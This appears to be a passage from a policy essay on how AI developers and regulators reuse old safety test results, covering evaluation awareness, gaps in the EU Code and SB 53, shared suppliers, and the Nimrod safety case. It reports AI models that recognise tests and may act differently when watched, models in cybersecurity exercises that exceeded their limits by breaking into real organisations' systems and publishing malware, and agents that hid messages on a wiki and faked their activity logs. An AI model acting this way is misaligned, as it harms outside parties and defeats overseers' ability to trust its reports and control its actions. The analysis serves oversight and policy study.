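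A company could use more questions, but it would need about 9,000 per model to narrow the margin of error on the difference in scores to half a percentage point, assuming the models' errors were independent. More questions wouldn't help if they were too easy or the answer key was faulty. If the key had wrong answers for six of the original 200 questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score 97%. A test is *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that it can't distinguish a good model from a much better one.

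Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show that a hard test can reveal a wide gap between models. According to figures that the trade publication R&D World compiled from system cards, Mythos Preview with its safeguards off produced a full working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) for 70.8% of targets in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview's ratio of successes to failures was about 25 times higher. If Opus 4.8 scored 97% on an easy test, the same 25-fold difference would put Mythos Preview at 99.9%, and the gap would shrink from 62 points to 3.

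R&D World also cautions that benchmark versions and test set-ups differ between cards. A company that wants to claim a new model scores no higher than an old one should therefore run both on the same version with the same set-up, rather than copy the old score from an earlier card.

Evaluators can also become more dependent on evidence from earlier models when their tests are too easy to measure a new model's limits. In June 2026 METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests frontier models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR found that the tasks could no longer establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR therefore also relied on trends from previous models and a small amount of information from Anthropic, and judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably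 automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

METR was open about this and wrote that it would have to develop more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. A trend is better than no evidence, but it is a good guide only if the new model still follows it, which is the main thing a safety test should check.

### The same model under new conditions

A developer can make a model more dangerous without retraining it, for example by improving its *scaffolding*, the software around the model that lets it use tools and work through tasks in several steps. The trade association techUK reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found scaffolding to be a key factor in extending what AI can do.

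A model's speed can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly. Suppose each attempt at an attack has an independent 5% chance of success, and the attacker has time for 8 attempts before defenders notice. The chance that at least one succeeds is 34%. At 2.5 times the speed, the attacker has time for 20 attempts, and the chance rises to 64%. A test that measured the success rate per attempt would give the same result for both modes.

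Whether a result carries over also depends on each model's safeguards and who can use it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A test of what the model can do with its safeguards off applies equally to both, but a test of how often Fable refuses dangerous requests provides no evidence that Mythos would refuse them. If Anthropic judged Mythos safe for a small number of vetted organisations, it would have to reconsider that judgment before offering the model to the public.

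The Code covers most of this. Companies must run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which can include changes in user access, tools or computing power during use. When they compare models, they must compare individual versions, and the Code lists access to different tools as one way versions can differ. The list of differences in the third condition for a similarly safe model omits tools and access, but a company would struggle to argue that a dangerous new tool wasn't "other reasonable grounds" for concern.

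Test conditions can change too. AISI used to give AI agents internet access in some cybersecurity tests, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, agents used that access to act against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk tests, then resumed most of its testing around 1 October with tighter controls on internet access. This was a sensible response, but it makes older results harder to compare with newer ones. If a new model does worse than its predecessor did in the spring, it may be because the new model had less internet access.

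### Models that recognise tests

A test result is evidence about ordinary use only if the model behaves in the test much as it would elsewhere, which is harder to assume if the model suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) covers this problem. In one of the study's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

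A model could notice every test and still behave consistently. But if suspicion does affect behaviour, comparisons with older models can be badly misleading. Suppose an older model suspects a test in 20% of cases and a newer one in 96%, and both misbehave 5% of the time when they don't suspect a test and never when they do. The older model will misbehave in 4% of tests and the newer one in 0.2%. The developer would see a twentyfold improvement, although the two models would misbehave equally often whenever they thought the situation was real.

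These numbers assume an extreme effect, and the actual effect is disputed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training, in which case it should carry over to ordinary use, or from greater awareness of being tested, in which case it may not.

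In an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked the model's internal awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The forum writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't adjust the newer model's results to compare them with the older models' results. The 43% is also not comparable with AISI's 96%, because the two figures come from different tests and measure different things.

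The comparison can become outdated quickly. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. If a developer had used a model from the start of that period as the reference for one from the end, the two would have differed greatly in how often they recognised tests, even if their safety scores were the same.

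A model's suspicion that it is being tested undermines bad results less than good ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied how Mythos 5 came to attack real people during an AISI test. They recommended that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests it thinks the situation is simulated. Developers therefore can't use a model's suspicion of a test to dismiss an old failure, but they should be more cautious about carrying forward an old success.

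The Code arguably requires this caution. It lists a model's ability to know whether it is being evaluated among the capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk. A developer that knows its new model recognises tests much more often than the reference model therefore knows of a difference in capabilities. Before treating the new model as similarly safe, the developer would have to explain why that difference couldn't foreseeably raise the risk, even if the two models had equal scores on every benchmark.

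### When old results are worth keeping

For many updates, repeating every test would achieve little. If a developer corrects how a model formats tables, the model's knowledge of biology is unlikely to change, and a few quick tests could confirm that. It would then be enough to assess what has changed, and the developer could spend the time saved on testing a model with new abilities.

Outside evaluators are also scarce. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time to test most risks. If each of Anthropic's five releases between June and November had needed a separate 20-day external evaluation for each of the Code's four main risks, the work would have taken 400 business days in a period of about 94, occupying more than four teams full time for a single company. The Code's chairs expected the rules to cover 5 to 15 companies. Most of them probably release models less often,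 and one team can sometimes test several risks together, but demand would still be high.

Evaluators already work with less time than the Code's 20 days. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days and ran only a small number of tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on what it knew about earlier models. The two periods aren't directly comparable, because METR's assessment was preliminary and covered only the model's ability to do AI research.

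External evaluation depends on access as well as time. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time. A company that doesn't give access to a willing and available evaluator can't reasonably cite a shortage of evaluators as a reason to rely on old results. The Code has a separate exemption for a real shortage. A company that searches early and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without an external evaluation, but it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

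Version numbers are a poor guide to which updates are minor. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", although the number had gone up by only 0.1. METR based this on a snapshot it elsewhere called "Model 3 Early", and recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release. Anyone applying its findings to the released model is therefore already carrying results forward from one version to another.

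Even a sound comparison of finished models can miss risks that arise earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of OpenAI's model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, points out that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. It wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit from this, but it is right about timing. A developer could show that its new model was no more dangerous at release than the last one, even if it had lost control of an early version during training.

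## Risks that no framework covers

Some coverage gaps are easy to find by comparing the frameworks' lists of risks. For example, the EU Code has a category for manipulation and SB 53 does not. Four other gaps are harder to see because each framework looks complete when read alone. Several reviews may rely on the same test, harm may happen at a stage when few duties apply, many organisations may depend on one supplier, and several companies may each control one part of a product.

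### Several reviews, one test

Suppose a product goes through three reviews, and each catches 90% of serious faults. If the reviews fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of those faults escape all three. If all three reviewers rely on the same test, they miss the same faults, and 10% escape. The product has three approvals in both cases, although a hundred times as many serious faults escape in the second.

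Most real reviews fall somewhere in between, because their failures are *correlated*: when one review misses a fault, the others become more likely to miss it too. Suppose none of the three reviews can detect a certain kind of fault, which makes up 5% of the total. If each review still catches 90% overall, it must miss about 5.3% of the faults it could have detected. The share that escapes all three is then

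5% + 95% × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%.

Nearly all of the missed faults come from the shared blind spot. Adding ten more reviews of the same kind would not bring the share of missed faults below 5%, and neither would improving the existing three until they caught every fault they could detect. Even a blind spot of 1% would let through 1.07% of faults, more than ten times the figure for independent reviews.

The way AI developers document their tests makes it likely that regulators and customers will rely on the same ones. For example, a developer can make its disclosures under California's SB 53 in a system card, report the same tests to the EU's AI Office, and send the card to a bank that wants to rent the model.

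Laws can also share a gap. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. The New York and Illinois laws therefore give developers more offices to report to, but they don't cover any incident that California's definition leaves out.

When overlapping rules rely on the same test, more people check how its results were interpreted. A bank's validator and an AI Office official ask different questions, and either may notice that the developer tested the wrong version or drew too strong a conclusion. But neither can find a fault from the results if the test had no chance of revealing it. Overlapping rules help find such faults only if at least one of them brings in new evidence, as the Code does where it requires an independent external evaluation.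 Even an outside evaluator may be only partly independent. For example, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own information when it assessed Mythos 5.1.

### Harm during testing

Developers test models for hacking ability partly so they can add safeguards before release. In 2026 some of these tests caused harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. In September Anthropic described a fourth case, from January, in a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

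All four happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access. But Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environment, had misconfigured it, and it was connected to the internet without either company knowing. Anthropic had deliberately left off the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its public products, which is normal when measuring what a model can do.

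Two of the models had the worst effects. One copied login details from a real company with the same name as the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. The other published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, including one that belonged to a security company.

Anthropic says the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. It accepts that either company could have made the incidents less likely by checking the environment beforehand or monitoring the exercises as they ran. Its instructions to the models also didn't specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but this doesn't settle who would be liable.

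The models' behaviour contributed too. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and explained away evidence that their targets were real. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and was impossible to solve within its permitted limits.

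A system card could accurately report a model's score on one of these exercises as evidence of its hacking ability. But nobody had carefully checked whether the exercise was safe to run, and readers would have no reason to ask.

The incidents also went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic began looking for them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. By the end of July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic's first search missed some records, so it found the January incident only in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with wide access to records and staff.

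### Which rules applied to the tests

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model. According to the act's text as reproduced by AGORA, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it. Running Claude in Irregular's environment therefore didn't require a report.

The act partly covers the earlier stages. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's development and use, and large developers send the state summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a developer that hasn't assessed what could go wrong in its test environments may have nothing to summarise on that subject. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of reporting duty gives companies a reason to assess less, unless the law also requires a minimum level of assessment.

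The duty to report critical safety incidents probably didn't apply to the Claude cases either. Only one category of incident, a model deceiving its developer, can apply without injury or damage, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

Hugging Face is a closer case. The act excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. Arnold and Llerena note that OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the act expressly excludes the type of safety test OpenAI was running, but that reading looks too broad.

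California had decided by 10 August that the attack wasn't reportable, which may have been too early. Later that month, according to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much more like deceiving the developer. For the incident to be reportable, the state would still have to conclude that it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this order is backwards, because officials often need the information in a report to judge the risk.

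The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents begins when a model is on the market, and that OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to an unreleased research model. The Code's full assessment isn't due until release either, though its lighter tests start earlier. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) argues that the attack was still reportable but that future incidents may not be.

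Whether the Act covers models that a company keeps for its own staff also "remains an open question", according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the problem to rules for ordinary products, which assume that development ends before use begins and that the danger comes from customers' use. AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments while still developing them, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. The paper contrasts this with drug trials, where a company has to submit its plans to the FDA before testing starts.

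### Can regulators act anyway?

Regulators have some powers that could make up for these missing triggers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently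 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

These powers narrow the gap in Europe, but they mostly help once a regulator knows that something has happened. The AI Office asked about incidents that the companies had already made public. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and exchanged messages on it for two months. Outside researchers discovered this activity, which no monitoring system had caught. OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the Commission, even though nobody has shown measurable harm. This is an encouraging sign that companies won't always read the duty as narrowly as possible.

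Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that in extreme cases the office can require a company to withdraw or recall a model. This is the office's toughest measure, but it does little about a model the company never released.

General law fills only part of the gap. An expert quoted by KQED thought that a foreign state that deliberately carried out the Hugging Face attack would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. But that law covers intentional intrusion, so a company that didn't know its model was online would have a strong defence. Victims can sue for their losses, and a state can bring a case like California's against OpenAI, but both must first find out whose model it was. None of this requires anyone to examine a test environment before using it. The threat of a lawsuit gives developers a good reason to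 do so, but they still decide how thoroughly.

### Many organisations, one supplier

A bank that rents a model checks whether the model is good enough for its own use. Suppose 50 banks each use a fraud detection model, and each correctly estimates a 2% chance that its model will fail badly in a given year. If the banks use 50 unrelated models, about one model a year will fail, and the chance of ten or more failing in the same year is roughly one in 20 million. If they all rent the same model, and the likely cause of failure is a bad update from the supplier, all 50 banks will be hit together about once every 50 years. The average number of failures and each bank's estimate are the same in both cases, so the banks' individual assessments don't show the risk of failing together.

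Simultaneous failures do more damage than the same number spread out over time. When one bank blocks genuine payments by mistake, many of its customers can pay from an account elsewhere, unless every other bank is making the same mistake at the same time.

Lending has a similar problem, even when nothing breaks down. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their models make unrelated errors, a creditworthy person who applies to all five has a 0.001% chance of being refused everywhere. If the banks share a model and apply it in the same way, the chance is 10%. A validator at any one bank would see the same error rate in both cases.

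Financial authorities have warned about both problems. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. It was also concerned that firms might depend on a few suppliers they couldn't quickly replace. A survey published by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024 found that third parties supplied a third of the AI applications in British financial firms. The three model suppliers that firms named most often made up 44% of all the model suppliers they named.

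Regulators don't yet have a clear view of AI use and shared dependencies across the financial system. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, found in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025) that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked good data and common definitions. Individual banks can see even less. A bank may not know who else rents its model, or that two suppliers have built on the same one. The OCC doesn't require a bank to add up its own AI risks, and even if a bank did, the total would cover only that bank.

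The best reply is that governments can supervise the suppliers directly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, European financial supervisors named 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Britain has had similar powers since January 2025. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) that the government had still not designated any suppliers.

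Direct supervision is promising because it lets a supervisor look at all of a supplier's customers together for the first time. It could close most of the gap for outages at a designated supplier. It is less useful when a model runs reliably but is wrong about the same people at every bank, because these powers mainly concern whether services stay secure and available. Financial supervisors could look for shared errors by comparing results across banks, but every bank would need to record which underlying model it uses.

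Hospitals face the same risk but have less help in dealing with it. Device regulators generally organise fault reports by product. If ten diagnostic tools from different makers rely on one language model, a flaw in that model could appear in the records as ten unrelated problems, each with too few cases to prompt an investigation.

### A clinical tool with three responsible parties

A shared supplier can also make it harder to tell who should have prevented an injury. In an invented case, a software company sells an EU hospital a tool that reads patients' records and warns doctors about allergies before they prescribe a drug. The tool runs on a general-purpose model that the company rents from an AI developer.

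The developer has told its customers that the model becomes less reliable with very long documents, so the software company sensibly has the tool send the model only the latest 100 pages of each record. In the company's clinical study, where few patients had records longer than that, the tool found 98% of allergies. The instructions for use mention the limit.

A year after buying the tool, the hospital merges its records with those of a nearby clinic. One patient's file grows from 80 pages to 240, which pushes a 15-year-old note about a penicillin allergy out of the latest 100 pages. The tool displays "no allergies found". A doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction.

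The AI developer's duties barely cover this failure. The AI Act requires the developer to tell companies that build on its model about the model's capabilities and limits, which it did. If it signed the Code, it must also assess systemic risks. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter applies to models, not the AI systems built from them, although signatories agree to consider foreseeable uses in other software and recognise the importance of cooperating with the companies that build it. In any case, a missed allergy isn't a systemic risk. SB 53 would not cover the failure even if it killed 60 patients at 60 hospitals, because the deaths would hardly come from a single incident and the model did none of the things the act lists.

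The software company has the most demanding duties. Device law makes it responsible for the safety of the whole product, including the part it rents, and a notified body has to assess a tool of this kind. The company is probably at fault, because it could have foreseen that some hospitals keep long records, and the on-screen message should have read "no allergies found in the latest 100 pages". But its study was sound for the records it used, and a notified body that read the study might well have accepted it.

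The hospital has to use the tool as instructed and monitor how it performs. The AI Act's version of these duties doesn't apply to medical devices yet, so they come mostly from national health law and professional standards. The hospital watched for crashes and complaints, but a missing warning causes neither. Its IT department treated the merger as a storage project and had no reason to think it would change what data an allergy tool could access.

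When the three investigate, each can produce records that support its account. The model never received the page with the allergy on it. The tool worked as specified. The hospital had bought a certified product and had not changed its settings. But nobody had tested the tool with the merged records.

Existing law deals with this gap better than with the others. The device maker can't avoid liability by blaming a supplier, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient can claim against the maker, and also against a component's supplier if the component was defective. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. The patient wouldn't have to work out which company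 made the mistake before bringing a claim.

This largely settles who pays and gives the maker a financial reason to ask how hospitals will use its product. But it leaves open who tests the tool after a hospital changes its records, because the maker may not hear about the change and the hospital may not realise that it matters. Their contract could require the hospital to tell the maker before changing the records the tool reads, and the maker to supply a few dozen test records with known allergies, some noted many years back. A hospital could run the tool on these records in an afternoon, and in this case the first long record would have exposed the problem.

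## Why relabelling happens and why it is hard to see

The hospital, the software company and the AI developer in the allergy example all kept honest records, but none of them had run the test that mattered. Something similar, though less honest, happened in real life. In 2006 Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) lost a Nimrod aircraft and the 14 people on board, about 18 months after a *safety case* for the fleet was completed. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

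### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew received fire and smoke warnings almost together. Six minutes after the first warning, another pilot saw the aircraft explode. The fire had started where the crew couldn't reach it and where no automatic system could put it out. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009), gave this account in a speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013).

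*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's summary, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air pipe. Engineers had fitted the pipe in about 1969, an air-conditioning system that drew on it in about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. *MASSC Issue 3*, the Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, adds that quite possibly nothing on the aircraft failed. The overflow valve and the pipe may both have worked as designed.

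Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) prepared the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

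Haddon-Cave found that many of these people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They used an old result to support a new claim without checking the premises. The Nimrods had carried permanent refuelling equipment for only about half of those years, and the RAF had flown them much harder since the late 1990s.

The Military Aviation Authority lists several points on which the safety case was wrong about the aircraft.

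| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| Crews used the hot-air pipe only to start the engines | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipework cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight |

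If the claimed leak rate was for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks in a year would have required 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 aircraft flying continuously. The rate may have been for each coupling, which would be less absurd, but the authority still considers it far too optimistic.

A mechanic or crew member could probably have corrected most of these entries. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, helped draw up the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a talk to a nuclear industry conference (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

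BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air pipe, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job, and the review found that it deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session. The MOD team didn't read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved them without having read any.

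The MOD team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader later said an explosion in that part of the aircraft should have had a higher grade than "improbable". A hot-air duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004 had also been a warning. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, nobody considered what it meant for the safety case, which was still unfinished.

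Haddon-Cave describes safety cases for old military equipment as "archaeology", because people dug up design and compliance documents from decades earlier. Presenting those documents as proof of present safety is relabelling. The imaginary fire suppression system and the undisclosed hazards are worse than relabelling, because a relabelled result can still be true.

### Structures that satisfy outsiders

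The sociologists Meyer and Rowan offered a general explanation for paperwork of this kind in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many of their official policies, departments and procedures because outsiders expect them. These bring an organisation legitimacy and money, whether or not they improve its work. The official rules often suit the actual work badly, so the organisation lets the work depart from them, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*. Managers then avoid close inspection, which would expose the difference. People inside and outside the organisation instead assume that everyone is competent and acting in good faith.

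Meyer and Rowan called the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent" and thought it might even be the best way to get people to do their jobs well. If they are right, a compliance team can relabel a whole file of tests without anyone lying.

They expected decoupling mainly where outsiders can't easily judge the product. An education, for example, is much harder for a customer to inspect than a car. Protection against rare disasters is harder still to judge. A fleet with a 2% chance of a fatal fire each year has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a fleet ten times safer has a 98% chance. After ten years, neither fleet would probably have had a fatal fire, so their records would look the same.

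Much of the Nimrod story fits Meyer and Rowan's account. Three organisations trusted one another's competence, and the sign-off was ceremonial. But Meyer and Rowan also thought that people whose official procedures were ceremonial would commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. On the Nimrod, the practical work was weak too, because nobody was tracking the trend in fuel leaks. BAE Systems' silence about the open hazards also doesn't look much like good faith.

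The theory is also hard to refute, because a company that rarely inspects its work counts as avoiding inspection, while a critic can call frequent inspections ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan offered propositions and examples but did not test the theory.

### Audits that check the system

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, studied auditors, who are supposed to catch such problems. *The Internal Control Explosion* summarises his claim that auditors moved from checking outcomes to checking systems. For example, an auditor might check that a hospital has a procedure for counting the patients it cures, rather than count them. A summary of Power's work for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, gives the example of value-for-money audits. These were presented as a way to examine whether policies worked, but they tended to examine costs and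 easily measured outputs.

British safety inquiries found the same habit. Haddon-Cave complained that auditors of military safety cases looked at process more than substance. He also cited the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector testified that audits tended to "chase paper trails" and that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

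Yet the Nimrod case gives Power's argument weak support, because even an audit of the process would have caught the problem. With 40% of the hazards open, an auditor who checked five at random would have had about a 92% chance of finding at least one open hazard. The MOD team never properly appointed the independent safety adviser who should have done this check. The safety case failed because there was no real audit, so it is weak evidence about whether audits of systems work.

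Some regulators look beyond systems, as the FDA did when it objected to the testing in radiology AI submissions. In *The audit society*, Power (2000) reconsidered his argument and concluded that many of his claims needed more empirical support. He also wanted more research to show that auditing had grown outside Britain too.

### When judges accept the paperwork

The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that organisations can change what a law means by how they respond to it. In her example, employers responded to American law against job discrimination with grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. Managers came to see these as compliance, and eventually judges did too. She called this *legal endogeneity*, because the meaning of the law comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

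Unlike Meyer and Rowan, Edelman had systematic data. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures. Krieger, Best and Edelman used the same opinions in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* and found that employers fared much better when judges inferred from such structures that there had been no discrimination, without examining whether they worked.

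This is good evidence that judges deferred, but weaker evidence that their deference decided the cases, because a judge who already finds an employee's claim weak may mention the grievance procedure as one more reason to dismiss it.

The judges' inference was poor in any case, because knowing that an employer has a structure that nearly every employer has barely helps to tell good employers from bad ones. Suppose 90% of employers that don't discriminate have a grievance procedure, and so do 80% of those that do. A judge who starts with a 50% estimate of the chance of discrimination should lower it only to 47% on learning that the employer has a procedure. To learn more, the judge would have to ask how many complaints the employer upheld and what happened to the people who complained.

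The same reasoning applies in California, where SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework, so having one is no evidence that a developer is careful. The legislature also openly made each company's own framework the standard for judging that company, a step Edelman thinks judges took gradually.

Edelman's theory fits the FDA less well. When the agency refused Harrison.ai's petition, it declined to infer competence from a past clearance, an inference the judges in her theory might have made. FDA reviewers are specialists and can ask for test data, whereas a judge in a discrimination case usually has no special knowledge of personnel management. Deference is probably more common where the person assessing the evidence has little expertise, which is worrying for a law like SB 53 that a court may have to interpret.

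### Too much to do and too little guidance

People may also relabel tests because they are overworked or unsure what the law requires. These explanations don't depend on a theory of legitimacy.

The MOD was under strain. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, describes a target of cutting the defence logistics organisation's costs by 20% in five years, repeated reorganisations, and growing demands from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. An airworthiness team warned in 1998 that the Nimrod force had too few people for its workload, but officials dismissed its report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the failures of the people who ran the project team but didn't excuse them.

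The team had too little attention from senior staff, and gave the project to a relatively junior person without enough supervision. A short deadline can't have been the main cause, because the safety case took almost four years.

Vague duties give AI companies a better excuse for reusing tests. A company that has to "describe an approach" to a risk, with no minimum standard, can't know which new test would satisfy the regulator, so it will understandably send the tests that exist. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, as METR's ten days with Mythos 5.1 showed. Regulators invite reuse too, and a manager who accepts the invitation isn't doing anything suspicious. The MOD's procedure for safety cases has a section headed "Use of Existing Safety Information", and the EU's AI Act allows device makers to keep a single file.

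If relabelling comes from haste and confusion, it should decline once organisations have time, clear rules and enough staff. But if it comes from a need to look responsible, as Meyer and Rowan's explanation suggests, it should continue for as long as outsiders can't see the results. The EU has postponed its high-risk AI rules to December 2027, which may provide a rough test. If companies' files at that date consist mostly of old tests under new headings, lack of time will be a poor explanation, though lack of guidance might still be a fair one if the technical standards remain late.

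### What an outside reader can't see

A company's documents mostly record what its staff did. They include protocols and scores for the tests staff ran, but nothing about tests that nobody thought of. A reader therefore sees a long list of completed work and has to identify any missing tests from memory or another source.

Anyone who opened the Nimrod's hazard log could have seen that hazard H73 was unresolved. The danger from the overflow valve was not in the log, because the safety case never identified it. The RAF already knew from experience that fuel could escape through that valve during refuelling and run back into the fuselage, but a reader would have needed the incident records, or a conversation with a mechanic, to notice the omission.

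Careful wording can hide such an omission without being false. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York whose work the Military Aviation Authority summarises, warns about the claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated". A team can make this claim more easily if it identifies fewer hazards. If there are 50 hazards, a team that finds and controls only 20 can make the claim, but a team that finds all 50 and controls 45 can't.

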